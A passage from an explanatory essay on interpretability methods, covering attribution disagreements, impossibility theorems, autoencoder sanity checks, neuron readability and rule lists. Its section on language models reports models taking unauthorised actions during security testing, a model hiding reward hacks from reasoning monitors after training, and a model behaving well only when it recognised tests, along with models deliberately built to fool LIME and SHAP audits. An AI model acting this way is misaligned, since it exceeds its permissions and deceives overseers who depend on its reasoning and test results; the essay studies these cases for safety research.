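Only the warned participants who saw TCAV results rejected the network. The other explanations moved people to the middle of the scale, so they may have prompted some doubt, but the influential training images also moved people there when the network was sound.

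*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score that works for every type of explanation. The earlier study's figures are consistent with this argument. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave only weakly similar maps for the faulty and sound networks, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. But someone with a single network has no sound one to compare it with, and the difference between the maps would not identify a hospital tag as the shortcut.

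The COVID-19 study is a partial counterexample, because its maps did draw attention to the side markers. But those markers were visible and appeared in the images the researchers examined. A blur, or a cue missing from those images, would have been much harder to notice.

### When methods disagree, and when the tests do

People who use several explanation methods often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs, but not when just the numbers differed, since nearly all of them knew that LIME's coefficients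 and Shapley values are not comparable. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four datasets and confirmed that such conflicts are common. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

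Two explanations can conflict and both be correct. The previous section gave six correct sets of attributions for one applicant. Even opposite signs can both be right if one method measures the effect of a small change from the applicant's actual income and the other compares the applicant with an average one. But someone who doesn't know what each method measures cannot safely use either.

The obvious remedy is to test both explanations and keep the better one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the tests conflict as well. One of them, *infidelity*, adds up the attributions of whatever features the tester removes, compares the total with the actual change in the model's output, and averages the squared error:

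infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

For the loan applicant who scores 80, the gradient gives income 60 points and low debt 50, while Shapley values give 40 and 30.

| Removed | Actual drop in score | Drop predicted by 60 and 50 | Drop predicted by 40 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Low debt | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Both | 70 | 110 | 70 |

For the same model, applicant and formula, which explanation scores better depends on how the tester removes features. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the gradient is perfect and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 400. If the tester removes both features together, the Shapley values are perfect and the gradient has an infidelity of 1,600.

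Two other common tests apply to explanations that list a few important words. *Sufficiency* measures how much the prediction weakens when only those words remain, and *comprehensiveness* measures how much it weakens when they are removed. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough to make the model confident that the review is positive. An explanation that lists only "superb" gets the best possible sufficiency score, because that word alone preserves the prediction. But it scores as badly on comprehensiveness as an irrelevant word would, because "excellent" keeps the model confident after "superb" is deleted.

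Some tests also favour a method because of how it is built. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to make attributions add up to the change in output will trivially pass a test of whether they do.

In 2022 Krishna and colleagues hoped that better metrics would settle such conflicts. Shanklin and colleagues think several metrics will always be legitimate, because "accurately represents the model" leaves open which changes to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They advise justifying those choices by what the explanation will be used for. This seems right, since an applicant who is about to lose their job cares what happens when income alone disappears, which makes the first row of the table the relevant test for them.

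### Inputs unlike anything in training

Most of these tests remove part of the input and replace it with something else, such as a black patch, an average value or a gap in the text. The output may then change only because the input is unusual. According to Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, the test then measures how the model extrapolates. Explanation methods that work by removing features have the same problem, so a method and its test can agree because they share the same error.

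A control helps, as the random patches did in the COVID-19 study. For example, a tester who deletes five supposedly important words should also delete five random ones.

Related features cause a subtler version of the problem. Suppose a lender's records contain both monthly and yearly income, and one model uses only the monthly figure while another uses only the yearly one. The two models treat every real applicant identically, but SHAP credits different features because it also runs the models on invented applicants whose two incomes do not match. Both explanations are true to their models, but the difference between them affects no real applicant.

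A dishonest owner can exploit the gap between real and artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided purely by race or gender on real records but ignored both on the artificial inputs that the two methods rely on. On three datasets, covering reoffending, violent crime and credit, the standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for these models. An auditor who compared the models' decisions for real men and women, or real Black and white defendants, would have seen the discrimination at once. The study is a good reason not to accept explanations as proof of fairness from someone with an interest in the result. It is less relevant to honest developers, who have no reason to build such a model.

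### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People cannot use some attributions to answer the questions they have about a model, even when everyone is honest and the software computes every number exactly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

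An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose two lenders use models that score people on income alone, and both models give a score of 0 at the baseline, an income of zero. In the first model, the score rises steadily and reaches 40 at £50,000. In the second, it climbs to 60 at £40,000 and then falls, passing 40 at £50,000. For an applicant earning £50,000, any complete method must credit income with 40 points in both models. But earning a little more would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second, and the applicant cannot tell from the attribution which model the lender uses.

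The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the feature can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and that the baseline includes some values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple straight-line pieces further away, which ordinary neural networks are. Then for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both. Now suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the user's guaranteed chance of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance when the second is true. The theorem states that

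specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves this, with 50% for each.

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including contrived ones, so networks that people actually train might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, testing whether a user could tell from attributions which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results matter less than they seem to, because each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know the effect of changing one pixel.

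The theorem does not cover every case. Attributions are reliable if the model is linear. The gradient is reliable for a small enough change, and would distinguish the two lenders in the example above. Anyone who can run the model can also test a change directly, without an attribution. To find out whether an income of £55,000 would help, the applicant only needs the score at £55,000. Checking many features at once takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a watermark might appear, in a model whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. About 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful dependence on those pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

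Günther and colleagues ask what one explanation implies about other inputs. They start with all the models that a user considers possible, and keep those that match the prediction the user has seen. They then keep only the ones that would also have given the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the smaller set has fewer ways of treating a random sample of other people. The answer depends on what the user already knows about the model:

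| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function | the gradient cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a limit |
| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any smooth function | no closer input would change the decision |

In the uninformative cases, collecting more explanations does not help, because any finite number of them still rules out nothing about how the model treats a new sample of people. Software that searches for counterfactuals is not usually guaranteed to find the closest one, so in practice counterfactuals tend to be uninformative.

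The standard is very strict, because it counts only what a user can deduce with certainty. By the same standard, a user could deduce nothing about the next applicant from a thousand test results, since a deep enough tree can reproduce any thousand results and do anything elsewhere. People rely on test results anyway, because they assume that trained models are not that erratic. Günther and colleagues leave the question of what explanations make probable to future work. Their results cover only tabular data, and they accept that explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. For serious uses, they recommend that whoever provides an explanation also say how simple or stable the model is.

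### Information that is present but unused

As the previous section noted, an accurate linear probe does not show that the network uses the information it finds. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes recovered information accurately from randomised representations of text, and others in which probes found features in a model's word representations that the model never used. Researchers have responded by limiting how much a probe can learn, or by erasing the information and seeing whether the output changes. Madsen and colleagues think these methods reduce false discoveries but do not fully solve the problem.

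Intervening along the probe's direction, which is roughly what TCAV does, can also mislead. Suppose one layer of a lender's network has two activations, one for debt and one for the applicant's sex. The score changes by 10 for each unit of the debt activation and doesn't depend on the other. If the activation for sex is noisy and men in the data tend to have less debt, the most accurate probe for sex will use both activations. Its direction might be (0.6, 0.8), with the first number for debt. Moving one unit in that direction changes the score by 0.6 × 10 = 6. The intervention does change the score, but only through debt, so it would be wrong to attribute the change to sex.

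### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Sparse autoencoders are also hard to check, because nobody knows which features a language model really has. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 at a time, and trained four leading designs of autoencoder to recover them. When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers find in practice, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a good result. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when all the directions were equally common.

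The researchers then trained autoencoders on two real language models and compared them with versions in which they had fixed part of the autoencoder at random values or kept it close to those values. If the usual measures detect real features, the restricted versions should score much worse.

| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
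| Predicting from a feature's description when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a known concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling because it comes from an intervention. The test replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Even if such an edit succeeds, it does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

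Calling the strongest baseline "random" slightly overstates the case, though. Its directions start out random, but each can turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which leaves considerable room to learn. When the random directions were completely fixed, the rebuilding score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. The measures therefore do separate a trained autoencoder from a fully random one, but by less than people had assumed. On recognising concepts, completely fixed directions matched the trained version at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the large number of features, since some of the tens of thousands will line up with almost any concept by chance. They call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict" against the method.

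### Claiming only what a test supports

Some researchers both defend and criticise post-training explanation. Been Kim helped design TCAV and co-wrote the 2018 and 2022 studies with Adebayo and colleagues, as well as the impossibility theorems. None of this work concludes that people should stop explaining fixed models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then testing the model on it directly. Adebayo and colleagues advise using attribution maps to confirm that a model relies on a visible cue someone already suspects, on images that contain the cue and for the class it favours. Korznikov and colleagues propose their baselines as a routine check for new autoencoders.

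On this view, an explanation is a hypothesis to be tested by intervention, and the final claim should go no further than the test did. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) shows how specific the result can be. The study checked whether attributions for 116 sparse autoencoder features predicted what would happen when the researchers pushed the language model's activations along each one. In the linear version of the experiment, attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at 0.26 with how much each feature mattered and at about −0.05 with the direction of its effect, which is no better than chance. These attributions therefore support a rough guess about which features are important, but no claim about whether a feature makes an output more or less likely.

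This reply is convincing for any claim that someone has thought to make. It helps less with shortcuts that nobody suspects, because a person has to choose what to change in an intervention. An explanation that fails strict tests of faithfulness may still be useful there, by suggesting possible shortcuts for researchers to test for.

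## What can be learned by looking inside today's large language models?

A lender's model only returns a score, but many of today's large language models work as *agents*. Software runs the model in a loop, carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it, so the model can run programs, browse websites and send messages with little supervision. When an agent does something it should not have done, people need to know why. It may have misread its instructions, represented a real computer system as part of an exercise, or represented the system as real and attacked it anyway. The log of its actions could look the same in all three cases, but the developer would have to fix something different in each.

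Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security testing. Anthropic attributes them to an operational security failure and to two problems in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Developers can find the security failure in ordinary logs, but the diagnosis of motivated reasoning is a claim about how a model got from its instructions to its actions, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

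### What written reasoning leaves out

The obvious place to look is the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning most current models write out in plain language before they answer or act. A second language model can check this reasoning automatically.

A model can reach its answer without using the reasons it writes in its chain of thought. Its layers also do a lot of computation for every token, but only the chosen token appears in the text. A chain of thought can therefore omit something that strongly affected the answer, even if every sentence in it is true.

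As models become more capable, their written reasoning may reveal less about how they solve problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a model can only solve a problem by writing down the steps, people can read them, but a more capable model may need to write down fewer steps or none.

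Models also differ in how much they can control what they write while reasoning. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. A monitor that relies on the written reasoning is safer if the model has little of this control, though having it is not evidence that a model is concealing anything.

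### Google's accidental penalty

A case published by Google shows what can go wrong if developers try to solve the problem by training models to reason in acceptable ways. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the grader's test cases and prints the expected results. The penalty also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning.

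The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its new model, gives these results, which Cheng quotes:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

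If the 26% rise in the signs of hacking means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a slight drop in hacking, although the total had risen by about a quarter.

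Google also looked at a comparable run in which the written reasoning was hidden from the grader. In that run, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them in the other run. Both runs were small, though, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large one. Google could measure the change only because it could recognise hacks from the solutions themselves, which is often not possible in normal use.

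The training changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts but did not stop it from taking them. A model interpretable by design needs some constraint that ties the explanation to the computation. Rewarding or penalising the text does not provide that constraint, and may weaken any connection that already existed. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who want to keep the reasoning useful therefore have to tolerate finding bad things in it.

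### Investigations before a release

The other source of evidence is the model's activations. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it behaves badly when it has the opportunity, and these tests are useful only if the model behaves the same way in real use. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them for that reason.

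Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this using a *steering vector*, a direction in activation space that researchers add or subtract while the model runs. They derived it from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In outline, with a standing for the activations at one layer:

v = a(prompt that suggests a test) − a(prompt that does not)

steered activations = a − c × v

The number c sets how strong the push is. The model's parameters do not change. When the vector was subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in roughly 8% of cases.

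This correction mattered because a reader of the original result would have concluded that the model was safe in situations where it was not. But 8% may not be the model's true rate. The figure could be too low, because steering only partly removed the recognition of tests, or too high, because changing activations may cause bad behaviour as a side effect. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such work. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size helps because, like the random patches in the COVID-19 study, it shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the result.

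Steering requires researchers to suspect something first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended method, which Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It translates activations into sentences:

1. Run the model on some text and record its activations h at one point.
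2. Give h to a copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, which writes a description of it.
3. Give only the description to a second copy, the *reconstructor*, which tries to produce the original activations from it. Call the result ĥ.
4. Adjust both copies by reinforcement learning, so that ĥ comes closer to h.

The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with English text in place of the list of active features. A vague description makes h hard to reconstruct, so training favours descriptions that carry a lot of information about h.

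In the audit, some descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 was treating a situation as a test even though its written output never mentioned one. The researchers checked their case studies using independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and variations of the prompt. They also tested the method on a benchmark in which automated agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned, so the truth is known. Agents given the descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without access to the data used to misalign the model.

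The checks were necessary because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being interpretable or faithful. The verbaliser and reconstructor are trained together, so they could in principle come to use words differently from how a human reader would understand them. Similarly, the film-review networks learned to signal a good review by selecting the word "the".

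The post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the verbaliser can hallucinate the thinking it is supposed to reveal, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. Both objections seem right about a description used alone, but they are much weaker when investigators use the description as a lead and then confirm it in another way, as they did here.

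Incident investigations raise the same questions after the fact. Lindsey writes that they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation drove the decision. Unlike people who audit a model before release, investigators know exactly which moment to examine. But everyone involved already has a theory of what went wrong, and will be tempted to accept a fluent description that agrees with it.

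### Letting outsiders in

These methods all need a model's activations, so nobody outside the company that developed a closed model can use them on it without the company's help. That leaves the developer to explain its own model's misconduct. In August 2026, Anthropic announced plans for an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

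OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are better than asking the public to trust a company's account. How much better depends on details such as whether the assessors can run their own experiments on the activations or only read the company's results. The assessors' independence also varies. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. The talks don't make Goodfire's assessments wrong, but a company being audited isn't usually a potential buyer of its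 auditor.

### From full understanding to specific problems

The researchers in these investigations didn't understand the whole model and didn't need to. Yet for years the main goal of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside neural networks, was to reverse-engineer networks completely, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Two leading teams have since moved away from that goal.

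Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues write that they had been disappointed by the progress of the ambitious approach, including their own work, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. They give several technical reasons. Sparse autoencoders rebuild a network's activations with an error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one component of a network, others partly compensate, which is called *self-repair*, so the experiment understates what the disabled component normally does. And a model that works through a long task by calling tools and reading the results carries out a much more complicated procedure than a single pass through the network.

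The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured success by how well the autoencoders rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. Improving on this measure did not show what the autoencoders were good for, and the team learned more by trying them on practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would hold up better than others on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, autoencoders did not beat a vector from one pair of prompts. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

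The team now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, problems with a measurable answer that stand in for the real aim. In one, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. Nanda and colleagues warn that a proxy can also mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but fail on strategic deception.

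Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become a worse guide to what models do. The company also needs to investigate model misbehaviour and explain it to the public, and the team wants to anticipate how training will shape later models. The team still does some basic science, including research on how models generalise.

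*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a field judged by practical results will keep whatever improves a number and lose whatever produces understanding. The Sonnet 4.5 case gives this some support. Steering made the tests usable but did not explain how the model recognised them, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers' understanding was highly incomplete. That understanding was enough for deciding whether to trust a test result, but it would help less in predicting whether the next model will recognise tests in some new way that the same vector does not capture.

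Nanda and colleagues think ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several. In autumn 2026, a company made a new case for it.

### Goodfire's case for readable neurons

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that features share neurons. If that is right, a single neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of features, and people have to separate the features before they can study the network.

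In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, earlier helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition. The essay's best-known estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate *pole*. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood.

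Earlier estimates were much lower. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and modern models.

InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, had a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became a famous example of unrelated things sharing a neuron. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that both have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of them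 became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to what it calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron's role branches out as training continues. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron had two unrelated roles.

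#### The technical evidence

The essay is presented as a working hypothesis. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested related claims on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, many of the neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few experts.

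The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the network. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of these neurons' contribution comes from a small share of strong activations. The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped its activity by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

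Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways. First, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Second, agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Third, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could have repaired.

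The third result is the most convincing, because it measures what the neuron does for the model. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because, if a neuron responds to Colorado, a passage about Denver is much easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), from a separate group, Anthropic's programme for research fellows, provide partial support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model seemed incoherent when judged by its inputs, because it fired on a prompt about the password-cracking software John the Ripper and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it contributed the name "John" in both cases. They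 also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, but the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

#### Caveats and replies

Cammarata gives substantial caveats. The 90% figure depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether that is one role or several is partly a matter of taste, and Cammarata advises against being too confident in the number. Tigges and colleagues add that some neurons do have unrelated roles. Cammarata has also said that some people took the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

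The same summary reports that other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Someone could know the job of nearly every employee in a large company and still not know why it closed a factory. Similarly, labelling each neuron is a start on understanding a network, but most of the work of explaining its behaviour would remain.

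The number of neurons involved gives some idea of how much work. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each must keep active per token if its loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes compared, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
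|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a full account of one token from the largest Gemma 3 model would have 286,000 entries. Lipton raised the same problem for linear models with thousands of features. People would need a reliable way to summarise the list, and the summary could be unfaithful even if every label were accurate. inneratom-ai also reports that Goodfire's model needs about 12% of its active neurons, not 8%, when the neurons Goodfire left untouched are included. The study does not test the 90% estimate.

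The connections between components are another obstacle. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still hold that neurons mix several features, and argue that the connections between features would be hard to interpret even if the features were perfectly identified. Suppose one feature, for cheese, writes to the activations in the direction (1, 0), and another, for basketball, reads from them in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The connection between the two is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, which looks substantial, but it has no effect on the model's behavior if no text ever activates both features. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Someone reading only the network's weights would therefore find many connections that the model never uses, and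 could not tell them apart from the ones it does.

A description of a model that works on ordinary text may fail on the strange inputs that matter most for safety, which are the ones an incident investigator would examine. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that interpretability was supposed to help with unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

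#### Readable by luck or by design

Evidence from Goodfire and from Shone and Dunlap strongly suggests that people can read parts of an ordinarily trained network, which some advocates of interpretable design doubt. Neurons are clearly native, in Guide Labs' terms, because they are part of the computation that produces the output, and many of their labels seem fairly accurate. An explanation of a fixed model could then refer to the model's own parts, without a second network that may invent features or miss them.

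Guide Labs made the narrower objection that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing ensures that an explanation will be faithful. That objection holds even if 90% of neurons have one main function. Nobody trained Qwen3-32B to have readable neurons or specified which concepts they should stand for, and the neurons that matter in a particular incident could be among the few that people do not understand.

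According to Cammarata, the last layer of InceptionV1 became readable as a side effect of changes that engineers had made to help deep networks learn. A later change made for equally good reasons could remove that readability. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to the leading laboratories' models, whose architectures are not public.

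## How is a model built to be interpretable?

To reliably get a readable model, developers have to decide before training what people will read. This could be a few rules, a table of points, a set of curves, stored pieces of photographs or a list of named concepts. The readable part can be the whole model for tabular data such as loan records, but for images it is usually only the last step, after an ordinary neural network.

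### Rule lists

A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules that a computer checks in order, and the first rule that fits a person gives the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, trained one on records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. This is the entire model:

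| Rule | Whom it covers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men aged 18–20 | arrest |
| 2 | People aged 21–23 with 2 or 3 prior offences | arrest |
| 3 | People with more than 3 prior offences | arrest |
| 4 | Everyone else | no arrest |

Anyone can work out the list's predictions by hand and see what they might object to. The list predicts arrest for a man of 20 with a clean record, but not once he turns 21. It never predicts arrest for a woman with a clean record. It also doesn't factor in how serious the current charge is, so a judge who reads it knows to weigh that separately. Rudin points out that COMPAS doesn't use the current charge either, and that many judges may not know this.

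Training a rule list means finding the list f that minimises:

(share of training examples that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

The hard part is finding the best list. Older methods add one condition at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that moment, and Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions when 5 would be just as accurate. Checking every possible list would take far too long. CORELS, a program by Angelino and colleagues, avoids this by ruling out many lists at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33% of the examples wrong, so its total is 0.36 with 0.01 added for each rule. The program then tries two opening rules that misclassify 35% of the examples. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, because the first rule that fits a person determines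 the prediction. Every list that starts with this pair must therefore have a total of at least 0.37, so the program can discard them all. On the datasets the researchers tried, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and proved within about ten minutes that no list had a lower total.

That proof applies only to the training data and to lists built from a given set of conditions. It does not show how well the list will predict for new defendants. But if even the best possible rule list is inaccurate, the proof shows that the cause is the form of the model and not the search, which the older methods cannot show. Angelino and colleagues also warn against using their lists to make policy, since the lists are not causal and do not account for the consequences of a false alarm.

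The main weakness of rule lists is that long ones are hard to follow, because each rule applies only to people whom the earlier rules did not cover. That is easy to track at rule 3 above, but in a list of 200 rules, a reader must consider the first 149 to understand rule 150. A *falling rule list*, which must put the highest-risk groups first, partly remedies this because a reader who cares mainly about those groups can stop early.

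### Scoring systems

A *scoring system* adds up whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. People wrote scoring systems by hand long before machine learning. Rudin mentions a 1928 model of parole violation that gave points for being a "ne'er do well", and doctors have developed hundreds of such systems. The invented lender could give one point for adequate income and one for low debt, and approve anyone with two points. These rules would reproduce all four of its decisions, but not the four scores.

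To learn the points from data, software minimises:

(average logistic loss) + λ × (number of features that get any points)

where every point value must be a whole number from −10 to 10. The logistic loss is the usual measure of error for yes-or-no predictions, and it is largest for confident mistakes. The obvious shortcut is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its coefficients, but Rudin finds that this tends to give inaccurate models. It is easy to see why. Three coefficients of 0.4 would all round to zero, although together they add 1.2. RiskSLIM, a program from Rudin's group, searches the whole-number combinations directly and takes a few minutes for a moderate number of features. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to do the same job by hand.

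A person can see the full calculation, but the points do not show what causes the outcome. When features are closely correlated, very different sets of points may predict equally well. A feature may get zero points only because another feature provides similar information, so a system with no points for race can still reflect race through features associated with it.

### Additive models

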